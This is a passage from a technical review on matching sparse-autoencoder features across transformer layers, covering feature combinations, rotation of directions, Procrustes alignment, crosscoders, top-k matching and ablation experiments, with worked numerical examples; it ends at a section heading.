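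This may affect the dictionaries used for matching. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs were best at identifying properties of text from a few features when about 200 features were active per token. With fewer active features, decoder directions became much more similar to each other, which suggests mixing. The Gemma Scope SAEs that Balagansky and colleagues used have only 68 to 83 active features per token at layers 5 to 24. The comparison is rough because the dictionaries differ in width and training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also recommend the similarity measure only as one guide among several.

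#### Adjectives and nouns

Combinations are also less orderly in language models than in toy models. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) first confirmed that sufficiently wide SAEs can treat combinations as sums in artificial data, where an input with two known features activates roughly the same SAE features as the two do separately. They then tested several language models on phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel", using 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each. Adding adjectives usually deactivated between 20% and 60% of the SAE features active on the noun alone, and more adjectives deactivated more of them. If the features simply added up, the noun's features should all have stayed active.

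Bolik and colleagues applied the later layer's SAE to the streams of earlier layers and found that, in the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of these lost features had been active earlier in the model. They doubt that absorption is the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it showed similar losses, and they think interference between similar directions explains only part of the effect. Attention may also change the vector at the noun by bringing in information from the preceding adjective. The researchers consider it unsettled whether departures from simple composition come from the model or from SAEs.

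### Telling the two kinds of combination apart

A good first check is to apply the later layer's SAE to the previous layer's vector, as Bolik and colleagues did, and see whether the target is already active. If it is, the layer did not create the combination, and the earlier dictionary just represents it differently. Subtracting only the MLP output, as Droste and colleagues did, shows whether the target depends on the MLP.

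Comparing SAEs trained with different random seeds can help here too. Paulo and Belrose describe feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which can themselves be divided further. A combination that appears with only one seed is probably one of several possible divisions. But agreement between seeds does not prove that the model made the combination, because SAEs that all allow too few active features are under the same pressure to mix correlated features. We should therefore also vary the number of active features and the dictionary width. If a combined feature separates into its parents when more features can be active, the SAE is the more likely cause. Meta-SAEs, which break decoder directions into smaller parts, can help identify which parents to look for.

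How often two features occur together is weak evidence of whether they interact. *PolySAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose decoder has additional terms for pairs of features. The strength of these learned interactions had almost no correlation with how often the pair was active together ($r=0.06$). In an ordinary SAE, the covariance of two features correlated strongly with that frequency ($r=0.82$), but the comparison is uneven because covariance measures joint activity almost by definition. The PolySAE result suggests that features that rarely occur together can still interact strongly, but not that the language model itself uses the interaction.

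The most informative test would remove two suspected parents before the layer, separately and together, and let the model recompute the layer each time. If $z$ is the target's input before the SAE's activation function, the interaction is

$$I=z_{\text{both}}-z_{\text{first only}}-z_{\text{second only}}+z_{\text{neither}}.$$

Measuring the input matters because an SAE's threshold can make a sum look like a conjunction. Suppose that the target's threshold is 1.

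| Parents present | Input if the parents add up | Input if the MLP computes a conjunction | Activation in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| First only | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The activations are the same in both cases, but the inputs give $I=0$ for the sum and $I=1.2$ for the conjunction, so only the conjunction shows that the model itself combined the parent features nonlinearly.

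A sum ($I=0$) is harder to attribute, because the model may have added the parents together for a purpose, or the SAE may have merged two features that the model keeps separate. Varying the SAE's sparsity and width can help distinguish these cases. Applying the later SAE to the earlier stream also helps, but only if the information keeps its direction between the layers. If the direction changes, the target can be inactive in the earlier stream even though the information is already there.

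## Features whose direction changes from one layer to the next

Comparing directions can fail to match a feature to its counterpart in the next layer even when the model carries the feature's information forward intact, because the next layer may represent that information in a different direction.

Feature rotation affects some counts of unmatched features more than others. The correlation between two features' activations does not depend on their directions, so rotation alone cannot explain why more than half of the features in GPT-2 small had no match by correlation. Rotation is more likely to affect the "From nowhere" group in Gemma 2 2B, because Laptev and colleagues chose each predecessor by direction before checking whether it was active. If a feature has rotated far enough, top-1 matching may pick an unrelated predecessor, which will usually be inactive.

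### How additions can turn a direction

A layer only adds to the residual stream, but an addition can change a direction. Suppose that a feature contributes the vector $f$ when it is active, and that a layer writes a vector $w$, perpendicular to $f$, whenever this happens. The same information then has the direction of $f+w$. Since $f$ and $w$ are two sides of a right triangle, the angle between the old and new directions is

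$$\theta=\arctan\frac{\lVert w\rVert}{\lVert f\rVert}, \qquad \cos\theta=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lVert w\rVert^2/\lVert f\rVert^2}}.$$

| Length of $w$ relative to $f$ | Angle | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14° | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.89 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 2 | 63° | 0.45 |

A layer therefore has to write a vector at least as long as the feature's own to bring the cosine below a cut-off of 0.7. Smaller changes in direction add up over several layers. If each layer adds a new perpendicular vector half as long as the original $f$, the directions in neighbouring layers have a cosine of at least 0.89, but after four layers the cosine with the original direction is only 0.71.

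Adding a perpendicular vector turns a feature by less than 90°, because $f$ is still in the stream. To turn it by 90°, the layer must also remove all of $f$. If the layer removes a share $\beta$ of $f$ and adds a perpendicular vector $\gamma$ times as long as $f$, the feature turns by $\arctan(\gamma/(1-\beta))$. For example, removing half of $f$ and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as $f$ turns the feature by 63°.

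Suppose the MLP rotates a feature's vector by an angle $\theta$ without changing its length. It has to write the difference between the new vector and the old one, and this difference has a cosine similarity of $\sin(\theta/2)$ with the new vector. For a 90° rotation, $s^{(R)}$ is 0 if no other earlier feature has a similar direction, and $s^{(M)}$ is 0.71 if the MLP dictionary contains the difference as a feature. Laptev and colleagues' scheme would probably class the rotated feature as newborn, although the earlier feature already carried the same information.

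### Telling a turn from a combination

The later feature $f+w$ has the same cosines with $f$ and $w$ whether $w$ is a second parent or just a by-product of $f$. If $f$ and $w$ are perpendicular and equally long, both cosines are 0.71. The two cases differ in whether $w$ carries information that $f$ does not.

How often $w$ and $f$ occur together helps distinguish a feature that has only changed direction from a new combination. Suppose the MLP writes $w$ on 1,000 tokens. If $f$ is active on 995 of them, and $w$ is nearly always present when $f$ is, then $w$ adds almost no information beyond $f$, and the feature has only changed direction. If $f$ is active on only 300 of them, $w$ has a separate meaning and the later feature combines the two. When a feature only changes direction, the strength of $w$ is also proportional to that of $f$. If its strength varies independently, $w$ carries extra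 information even when the two always occur together.

Another check is whether $w$ has its own feature in the later residual stream dictionary. This is more informative than checking the MLP dictionary, which may contain a feature for $w$ in both cases because the MLP writes $w$ in both. If $w$ sometimes occurs without $f$, the residual stream dictionary needs a separate feature to reconstruct those tokens. If $w$ only occurs with $f$, a single feature in the direction of $f+w$ is enough, and sparsity favours it.

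A feature's direction can change for different reasons, and each needs a different correction. A layer may apply roughly the same linear map to the whole stream, so that many features turn together. It may also turn one feature without turning its neighbours. When information fills a plane or a larger subspace, two SAEs can learn different axes for it even if the model has not changed it.

### One linear map shared by many features

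A layer can turn many features at once if part of what it adds is a linear function of the stream. Write that part as $Mx$, where $x$ is the incoming vector. If $M$ is antisymmetric ($M^\top=-M$), then $x\cdot Mx=0$ for every $x$, so each vector receives an addition perpendicular to itself. In two dimensions, for example,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&-m\\ m&0\end{pmatrix}$$

turns every vector by $\arctan m$. This is the earlier case of $f+w$, applied to all features together.

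#### Procrustes alignment

If many features turn together, we can estimate the rotation and undo it before matching. The standard method is orthogonal Procrustes alignment. Let the rows of $X$ be the vectors for a sample of tokens before the layer, and the rows of $Y$ the vectors for the same tokens after it, with the average subtracted from each. The method looks for the orthogonal matrix $R$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that brings $XR$ as close as possible to $Y$:

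$$\min_{R^\top R=I}\lVert XR-Y\rVert_F^2, \qquad X^\top Y=U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad R=UV^\top.$$

The middle equation is a singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix into two orthogonal matrices, $U$ and $V$, and a diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ of nonnegative numbers. The solution follows because minimising the squared error means maximising the trace of $R^\top X^\top Y$. The trace is largest when $R$ cancels $U$ and $V$, so that it equals the sum of the entries of $\Sigma$.

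In a two-dimensional example, the earlier dictionary has $r_1=(1,0)$ and $r_2=(0,1)$. The layer turns both by 53°, so the later dictionary has $t_1=(0.6,0.8)$ and $t_2=(-0.8,0.6)$. On one token, only the first feature is active, with strength 2. On another, only the second is active, with strength 1. Leaving out the averages for simplicity,

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad Y=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&1.6\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad X^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}2.4&3.2\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

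Here $U$ is the identity, so $R$ is the last matrix. Multiplying $r_1$ and $r_2$ by it gives exactly $t_1$ and $t_2$.

| Target | Cosine with $r_1$ | Cosine with $r_2$ | With $r_1$ after alignment | With $r_2$ after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| $t_2$ | −0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |

Before alignment, top-1 matching with a cut-off of 0.7 pairs $t_1$ with the wrong feature and leaves $t_2$ unmatched. After alignment, the same matching finds both counterparts. A rotation can therefore cause a false match with a high cosine as well as a missed match.

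Alignment also helps to distinguish features that only rotated from features that combine several earlier ones. A rotation preserves the angles between features, so an equal sum of two perpendicular features from the previous layer still has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them after alignment. A feature that only rotated with the rest of the residual stream has a cosine near 1 with a single feature from the previous layer.

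Fitting the rotation to token vectors rather than to pairs of features matters because a rotation in 2,304 dimensions has about 2.7 million free parameters. It can map any set of up to 2,304 perpendicular directions exactly onto any other set of the same size, even if the two are unrelated. Testing the rotation on separate text is a further safeguard. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), which uses Procrustes alignment to compare hidden states at different layers, fits the rotation on a sample of training data and applies it to validation data. Strong and frequent features still dominate the fit, so the rotation may be inaccurate for rare ones.

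A general linear map $A$ can also stretch the stream, and then decoder and encoder directions need different corrections. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows this for maps between models, where the map itself transforms a steering direction, but the transpose of the reverse map transforms a direction used to read a concept. The same algebra applies between layers. If $A$ doubles the first coordinate, it takes the decoder vector $(1,1)$ to $(2,1)$, but an encoder vector $(1,1)$ has to become $(0.5,1)$ to give the same reading. The cosine between the two results is 0.8. For a pure rotation, the two corrections are identical.

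#### Evidence from fitted maps

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, applied Procrustes alignment to models of the same class as GPT-2 small, trained from scratch on about 8.9 billion tokens. In the earlier phase of these models, one rotation mapped a whole set of concept directions from layer to layer with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Oskin fitted the rotation to the token vectors, not to the concepts, and compared it with the assumption of no movement, so the high $R^2$ is not just due to the similarity of neighbouring layers. Oskin attributes the rotation to the antisymmetric part of each layer's linear response.

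In the later layers, where the model writes its prediction, the best rotation by contrast captured only 38% of the change. The stream also grew 1.74 times longer, which no rotation can do, and 64% of the resulting state could not be produced by rotating the earlier state. If larger models behave the same way, alignment should restore more matches in the earlier layers. Balagansky and colleagues found the worst matches in Gemma 2 2B in those layers, although uneven sparsity and less reproducible dictionaries may also explain them.

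Oskin also built a fixed random rotation into some models, at the boundary between the two phases. Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, the models reached the same quality, so the choice of directions seems to matter little. At such a boundary, top-1 matching would fail for almost every feature, even though each has an exact counterpart on the other side. These models would be good for testing alignment on SAE features because the rotation is known.

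*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares the best linear map of the incoming stream with the best rotation at each layer. The rotation accounts for most of what the linear map explains. The rest is shear, which changes lengths and angles, and the first layer has three to five times as much of it as any later layer. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) also finds an unusual change in the first layer, where the stream rotates from representing the current token towards representing the next one. At the start of a model, a general linear map may therefore be a better correction than a rotation alone.

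*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) gives a rough idea of the size of these turns from steering directions, which researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour. In four models with 28 to 34 layers, the absolute cosine between a direction and its version two layers away was about 0.5. At a distance of eight layers, it was close to the random level. The direction for a risk-taking persona was an exception, with a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.5 between versions 14 to 16 layers apart. The relations between different directions at the same layer changed much less, which suggests that the directions turned together.

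If steering directions two layers apart have a cosine of 0.5, the cosine between adjacent layers could take different values. If both layers turn the direction by the same angle in the same plane, each turns it by 30°, which gives a cosine of 0.87. If the second turn is perpendicular to the first, the cosines multiply, so each is about 0.71. Both values would pass a cut-off of 0.7, though the second only just. But steering directions are not SAE features, and estimation errors at each layer would lower their cosines even if the direction did not turn.

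The clearest demonstration with SAEs compares different models instead of different layers. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), an SAE trained on one model reconstructed the activations of a second model, trained from a different seed, worse than a constant guess. After a Procrustes rotation aligned the two models' activations, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance in small Pythia models. But agreement on which features were active rose only from 0.01–0.07 to 0.25–0.44, so a rotation can restore most of the reconstruction without restoring most of the individual feature matches.

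#### Removing what a linear map can predict

Some researchers use fitted maps to change what an SAE learns. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, fitted an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) between selected layers and trained the later layer's SAE only on the remainder:

$$r^{(L')}=h^{(L')}-\left(A\,h^{(L)}+c\right).$$

The researchers selected layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, and layers four, six or eight apart in Gemma-2-9B. The maps explained much of the variance in the later layers, but less when the layers were further apart. When the researchers replaced several Gemma layers at once with reconstructions, the model's loss rose by 0.74 to 1.09 with these SAEs, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary ones. In Pythia, the decoder directions were also less similar to each other. With 80 active features per token, each direction's cosine similarity to its nearest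 neighbor averaged 0.189, compared with 0.222 for ordinary SAEs.

These results suggest that separately trained dictionaries use many features to represent information that a linear map could have carried forward. They don't show how much of that information changed direction, because even a map that copied the residual stream would explain much of the later layer. An affine map can also predict a sum of two earlier features, so subtracting its prediction removes features that were passed on unchanged, changed direction or were added together. The remainder is a better guide to what the layers in between added, but it also includes nonlinear changes to old information.

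#### Multi-layer SAEs and the tuned lens

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) avoided having to match features between layers by training a single SAE on the residual streams of all layers, in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. Each layer's vector is a separate training example, so a feature has the same direction and index at every layer. If the model passes information on without changing its direction, the same feature should stay active from layer to layer.

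To measure this, the researchers treated a feature's activations as a distribution over layers and calculated its variance. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, with equal strength. The variance on each token is 0, because the feature is active at only one layer. Over both tokens combined, the average layer is 6 and the variance is 9.

Most features were active at many layers overall but at few layers on any one token. Lawson and colleagues had expected features to switch on at one layer and stay active in later ones. Over 10 million tokens, the variance in the layer at which a single feature was active was between 54% and 88% of the total variance over all features, depending on the model. On a single token, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of the variance for that feature.

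Rotation could cause this, since a turning piece of information would activate one feature after another. To test the idea, Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens, a method that learns a map for each layer so that its vectors decode to the model's final predictions. They transformed each vector before encoding it,

$$x'=x+W_{\ell}\,x+b_{\ell},$$

and reversed the map after decoding. This should bring all the layers closer to the basis of the last one. If a shared change of basis were the main problem, features should then be active at more layers.

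In the three Pythia models the researchers tested, the single-token share rose, and the activations on an example prompt were modestly more spread out over layers. But the variance for a feature over many tokens fell to between 37% and 41% of the total. This variance is the denominator of the single-token share, so its fall may explain part of the rise in that share. The researchers concluded that their findings stayed qualitatively similar.

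Another of their experiments is closer to the matching problem. They trained ordinary single-layer SAEs on Pythia-70m and tested each one on other layers.

| SAE trained on | Tested on | Variance unexplained | With the tuned lens | Later layer's own SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer 0 | layer 1 | 38.0% | 40.2% | 10.1% |
| layer 1 | layer 2 | 47.3% | 49.2% | 10.2% |
| layer 2 | layer 3 | 43.9% | 49.2% | 9.1% |
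| layer 3 | layer 4 | 47.4% | 48.3% | 13.6% |

The previous layer's dictionary fits badly, and the tuned lens makes the fit slightly worse in every case (the last column gives the values without the lens). If one shared linear change were the main difference between these dictionaries, a good correction for it should have improved the fit.

However, the tuned lens may not be a good correction, because it is trained to make correct final predictions. It need not preserve the directions of information the prediction doesn't use, or align neighbouring layers with each other. A Procrustes rotation fitted to each pair of layers would be a fairer test. Pythia-70m is also a very small model, and Lawson and colleagues found that neighbouring layers' vectors were more similar in larger models.

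### Drift in single features

A crosscoder can follow a feature that turns on its own. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained one on all the layers of an 18-layer model. It calculates each feature's activation once, from all the layers together, and then reconstructs every layer from it:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell}W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,a^{\ell}(x)+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^{\ell}(x)=W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell}\,f(x)+b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell}.$$

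Here $a^{\ell}(x)$ is the vector at layer $\ell$. The length of a feature's decoder vector for a layer indicates how strongly the feature is present there, and comparing the directions of its decoder vectors for different layers shows whether the feature's direction changes between them.

Most features were strongest in one layer and weaker on either side of it, often tapering gradually. Their directions were much more stable than expected by chance but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong. The amount of drift varied widely. One feature kept a fairly constant direction wherever it was strong, while another was present throughout the model and changed direction rapidly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the residual stream does not just passively relay these features.

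They found a possible mechanism by training a crosscoder on the stream before an MLP block and on the block's output. Many features were present in both. On average, a feature's directions in the two places were positively but weakly related, with wide variation between features. MLP blocks therefore appear to relay many features without nonlinear changes, "but along a different axis". If a block writes $w$ whenever $f$ is active, the stream after the block contains $f+w$. When $w$ is as long as $f$ and has a cosine of 0.2 with it, $f+w$ has a cosine of 0.77 with $f$.

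This is the most direct evidence of feature rotation, but Lindsey and colleagues present it as preliminary, and they don't say how many features rotate far enough to lose their match. A crosscoder also treats directions in different layers as one feature if they are active on the same inputs. If an early layer marks the word "Paris" and a later one always adds "capital of France", the crosscoder may show a single feature that rotates, even though the later layer has added knowledge.

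#### Shared features that look new

Crosscoders can also make existing features look new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied this in crosscoders that compare two models, the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A feature appears to belong only to the chat model if its decoder vector for the base model has almost zero length. The usual training loss can produce such a vector even when the base model has the feature, because the loss penalises the feature's activation times the sum of its two decoder vectors' lengths.

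A simplified case shows why. Suppose that a feature is active with strength 1 and really contributes a vector of length $a$ to one of the models. The crosscoder chooses a decoder length $d$ that minimises

$$(a-d)^2+\lambda d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\max\left(0,\;a-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

With $\lambda=1$, contributions of 0.4 in the base model and 2 in the chat model give decoder lengths of 0 and 1.5. The feature then seems to exist only in the chat model, even though the base model has a weaker version of it. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. A second problem is latent decoupling, in which the base model has the feature but the crosscoder reconstructs it there with other features.

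They tested for both by measuring how well an apparently new feature could explain the base model's reconstruction and its reconstruction error. Most of the 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model failed the test. A crosscoder that keeps only the largest activations in each batch, with no penalty on length, largely avoided both problems. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues give another reason for caution in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. They found that features exclusive to one model tended to be active more often and to respond to several unrelated things.

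The same loss could create false new features between layers, because a feature that is weak in one layer and strong in the next has the same two lengths as in the example. But researchers would have to change Minder and colleagues' test before using it across layers. The test checks for the chat model's direction in the base model, which makes sense when the two directions are similar. If a feature has turned between layers, its later direction explains little in the earlier layer, and the test would wrongly classify the feature as new. Aligning the layers first would reduce this problem for features that rotate together, but not for those that turn independently.

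### Rotation inside a subspace

Some information has no single direction. The days of the week, for instance, can form a circle in a plane, and any two perpendicular axes describe that plane equally well. Suppose the earlier layer's SAE uses axes at 0° and 90°, and the later layer's uses axes at 45° and 135°. Each later axis has a cosine similarity of at most 0.71 with any earlier one, even though the plane is the same in both layers.

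Comparing whole subspaces solves this. Put the two axes of each layer into the columns of $V_{L-1}$ and $V_L$. The singular values of $V_{L-1}^\top V_L$ are the cosines of the angles between the two planes. In the example,

$$V_{L-1}^\top V_L=\begin{pmatrix}0.71&-0.71\\0.71&0.71\end{pmatrix},$$

and both singular values are 1, so the planes are identical.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed an SAE whose features can be subspaces. It replaces each decoder direction with a small group of directions, and sparsity limits the number of active groups. They prove that, at the minimum of the training loss, one group captures a multi-dimensional feature if the group is large enough. This solution is unique except for the group's position in the dictionary and a rotation of its axes. Two such dictionaries could therefore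 learn the same subspace with entirely different axes, so researchers should match whole groups rather than individual axes. Dalili and Mahdavi aimed to reduce feature splitting within one dictionary, and using their design to match features across layers would be a new application.

Dalili and Mahdavi show that ordinary SAEs tend to cover a circle with many directions, each for a small part, and that the number needed grows exponentially with the subspace's dimension. In a plane, this makes matching by direction easier. If the earlier dictionary has $N$ evenly spaced directions around the circle, any later direction in the same plane has a cosine of at least $\cos(180°/N)$ with one of them, which is 0.71 for four directions and 0.92 for eight.

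Matching by activity can still fail. Suppose that each layer has 16 features evenly spaced around a circle, that only the feature nearest to a point is active there, and that the later layer's features are shifted by half a step. Each later feature then has a cosine of 0.98 with the two nearest earlier features, but each of those is active on only half of the later feature's tokens. Top-1 matching keeps only one of the two, so the matched feature is inactive on the other half.

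SAEs trained on real models seem to fall between these extremes. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes curved structures spread over a moderate number of partly overlapping features. On the curve for temperature, a feature for cold weather is active at one end and a feature for extreme heat at the other. Goodfire recovered several such structures in Llama 3.1 8B by grouping features that tend to be active in related patterns. Researchers could match these groups between layers by the subspace each group spans, as with planes.

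### The share due to rotation

No study reports what share of unmatched features is due to rotation. The existing evidence only limits what a shared rotation can explain. It must leave some directions nearly unchanged, because many features match their predecessors without any alignment, especially in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B. A feature with a cosine similarity of 0.9 with its predecessor has turned by no more than 26°.

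Researchers could use existing SAEs to estimate what share of the features with no counterpart have only changed direction. They would collect the features whose best cosine similarity with the previous layer's dictionary is below 0.7, then search for an earlier feature whose activation correlates with each one at 0.95 or above. A feature with such a partner is probably the same feature in a new direction, since the two have nearly the same activity. Removing the partner before the layer would help exclude pairs that respond to the same words through unrelated mechanisms.

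Repeating the cosine comparison after a Procrustes alignment would then distinguish features that rotated together from features that drifted individually. Suppose 1,000 features have no match by direction, but 200 of them have a partner in the previous layer with highly correlated activations. If alignment raises the cosine with that partner above 0.7 for 150 of the 200, shared rotation accounts for 15% of the unmatched features and individual drift for up to 5%. The estimate would miss features that changed direction if the two SAEs also split or absorbed them differently, because their activations would no longer be highly correlated.

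## What is gained by allowing several matches per feature

Some unmatched features have a good predecessor that ranks second or third by cosine similarity, so top-1 matching discards it. Keeping the $k$ most similar candidates recovers it. But a longer list also gives unrelated features more chances to count as matches, so a drop in the number of unmatched features doesn't prove that the matching rule is better.

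### The top-k transition matrix

Laptev and colleagues collect the matches between two dictionaries in one matrix. With a row for each target and a column for each earlier feature, it is

$$T=\mathbb{1}_{x>0}\!\left(\mathrm{top}_k\!\left(W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(L)\top}\,W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(L-1)}\right)\right).$$

The product inside contains the cosine between every target and every earlier feature. The operator $\mathrm{top}_k$ sets all but the $k$ largest entries of each row to zero, and the indicator sets the remaining positive entries to one.

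Suppose the earlier dictionary has three perpendicular features, $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, and the later one has $t_1=0.8\,r_1+0.6\,r_2$ and $t_2=0.6\,r_2+0.8\,r_3$. The cosines and the matrices for $k=1$ and $k=2$ are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6&0\\0&0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad T_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad T_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

$r_2$ accounts for 36% of the squared length of each target, but it is not a predecessor of anything when $k=1$. Setting $k=2$ makes it a predecessor of both.

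Raising $k$ doesn't change a target's best cosine, so a feature that is unmatched by direction stays unmatched unless the rule combines candidates. One way to combine them is to compute the target's cosine with the best weighted sum of its $k$ candidates. This joint cosine tends to be higher by chance alone than a single cosine. For 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the five best candidates would give a joint cosine of about 0.17, and the 100 best about 0.5. A joint cosine of 0.7 is therefore strong evidence at $k=5$ but much weaker evidence at $k=100$.

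#### What extra candidates can repair

The easiest case is a near-tie between two candidate features in the earlier SAE. Top-2 matching keeps both, so the target counts as matched when either is active. The same applies when the earlier SAE splits a concept across several features, as with the separate features for lowercase and uppercase "l".

For sums, extra candidates recover the parents with smaller weights, as with $r_2$ above. This can fail if the earlier dictionary contains many variants of the largest parent. Suppose a target is $0.8\,p_1+0.6\,p_2$, and the dictionary also has five variants of $p_1$, each perpendicular to $p_2$ and with a cosine of 0.95 to $p_1$. Their cosine with the target is 0.76, so they all rank above $p_2$, and top-5 matching misses it. Choosing candidates one at a time avoids this problem. Subtracting the part of the target along $p_1$ leaves $0.6\,p_2$, so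 $p_2$ is chosen next.

Other failures remain at any reasonable $k$. A conjunction feature can have a cosine similarity of zero with each of its parents, in which case the parents rank no higher than thousands of unrelated features. When a layer rotates the whole residual stream, the true counterpart may be far down the list, and aligning the layers with Procrustes is a better remedy than lengthening the list. If the earlier SAE never learned the feature, the list cannot contain its counterpart.

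### Removing one predecessor or five

The experiment in which Laptev and colleagues removed predecessors also compared matching rules. They took 35 texts from FineWeb and five random tokens from each. For each token, they sampled up to 25 active features at each of layers 6, 12 and 18. This gave 13,106 active features, close to the maximum of 13,125. They then assigned predecessors to each feature in four ways:

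- permutation, which uses the feature's one-to-one partner;
- top-1, which uses the most similar feature;
- top-5, which uses the five most similar features and counts them as an active predecessor if at least one is active;
- random, which uses one of the five most similar features, chosen by chance.

To remove a predecessor with activation $a$ and decoder direction $d$, the researchers changed the vector $h$ at the predecessor's place in the model, on that token only:

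$$h\leftarrow h+(r-1)\,a\,d.$$

Setting $r=0$ subtracts the predecessor's whole contribution. The model then computed the later steps from the changed vector, so removing a feature from the previous residual stream could also change the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks.

The first measure, the success rate, is the share of cases with an active predecessor in which the target became inactive. The second, the activation change, is $1-z_{\text{new}}/z_{\text{old}}$, where $z$ is the target's activation. This change is 0.75 if the activation falls from 4 to 1, and 1 if the target becomes inactive.

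Compared with top-1 matching, top-5 matching found many more targets with active predecessors in several places, especially in both the residual stream and the MLP output. The two methods had similar success rates for MLP and attention predecessors. They differed mainly when a residual predecessor was active together with one from another place, and the researchers think top-1 matching may miss some causes in those cases.

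The random choice did much worse than top-1. Inactive candidates can't explain the gap, since the success rate includes only cases with an active predecessor. The random choice also picks the top-1 feature a fifth of the time, so the other four must do even worse on average. For example, if top-1 succeeded in 50% of cases and the random choice in 20%, the other four would average only 12.5%, assuming all five were active equally often. A lower-ranked candidate is therefore usually a weaker cause on its own, although several together may still matter.

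#### Comparing the success rates

The success rates are hard to compare because each matching rule's rate counts only the features for which it finds an active predecessor. Suppose that among 1,000 features, top-1 matching finds an active predecessor for 500, and removing the predecessor deactivates 200 of those features. Top-5 matching finds active predecessors for 800, and removing them deactivates 280. The success rate falls from 40% to 35%, even though removal deactivates 80 more features.

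The most informative features would be those that top-1 matching puts in "From nowhere" but top-5 matching does not. The experiment excluded features already in the "From nowhere" group, and Laptev and colleagues did not report separate results for features that left the group under top-5 matching. We therefore know that top-5 matching finds more active candidates, but not how many of the additional candidates influence their targets.

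Removing up to five features also subtracts more from the vector than removing one, which could deactivate a target even if the features were unrelated to it. A fair control would remove unrelated features with the same total strength. Kaneko and colleagues used such a control to study effects on a model's output. In GPT-2 Large, removing the most active of their features had 1.52 times the effect of removing other active features matched in strength.

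#### What happens after a removal

When the target was a "From nowhere" feature, a removal was in many cases as likely to leave it active as to deactivate it. Laptev and colleagues take this as a sign that their method misses some causes.

A target can stay active after its predecessor is removed. Suppose the target's input is 4 and its threshold is 1, and the predecessor has a strength of 4 and a cosine of 0.7 with the direction the target detects. If the layer's blocks don't react to the removal, the input falls by 2.8 to 1.2, which is still above the threshold. The remaining 1.2 comes from other features or from parts of the vector that the earlier SAE doesn't represent. On a token where the predecessor is absent from the start, the same sources could activate the target by themselves and put it in "From nowhere".

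The results for partial removal fit this explanation. When the researchers gradually lowered $r$ from 1, the target's activation did not fall in proportion. They attribute this to other pathways that still carry the information.

One result suggests some noise in the measurements. After the researchers removed an MLP predecessor, a few targets gained an active attention predecessor, even though attention comes before the MLP in a layer. The researchers did not expect this and, because it was uncommon, attribute it to sporadic behaviour in the model's computations.

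### How many matches chance produces

Top-5 matching counts a match if any of five features is active. If each is active on a share $p$ of tokens, independently of the target and of the others, the probability of at least one match is

$$1-(1-p)^5.$$

In Laptev and colleagues' scheme, this happens in three places at once, so top-1 matching checks three candidates and top-5 checks 15.

| Share of tokens on which each candidate is active | 1 candidate | 5 candidates | 3 candidates (top-1 in three places) | 15 candidates (top-5 in three places) |
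|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 3.0% | 14.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 22.6% | 14.3% | 53.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 67.2% | 48.8% | 96.5% |

Most features are active on few tokens. If 15 candidates were each active on about 0.5% of tokens, the average rate, they would produce a match by chance about 7% of the time. A single frequent candidate can raise this probability sharply. If one of five candidates is active on 20% of tokens and the other four on 1% each, the probability of a chance match is 23%.

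Real candidates are not independent. The five most similar features often belong to one family and are active on the same tokens, which lowers the chance rate. Five candidates that are always active together give no more chance matches than one. The chance rate can rise when a candidate and the target are active in the same kind of text, such as computer code. They can then match more often than their overall frequencies suggest, even if neither influences the other.

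#### A control with random sets of five

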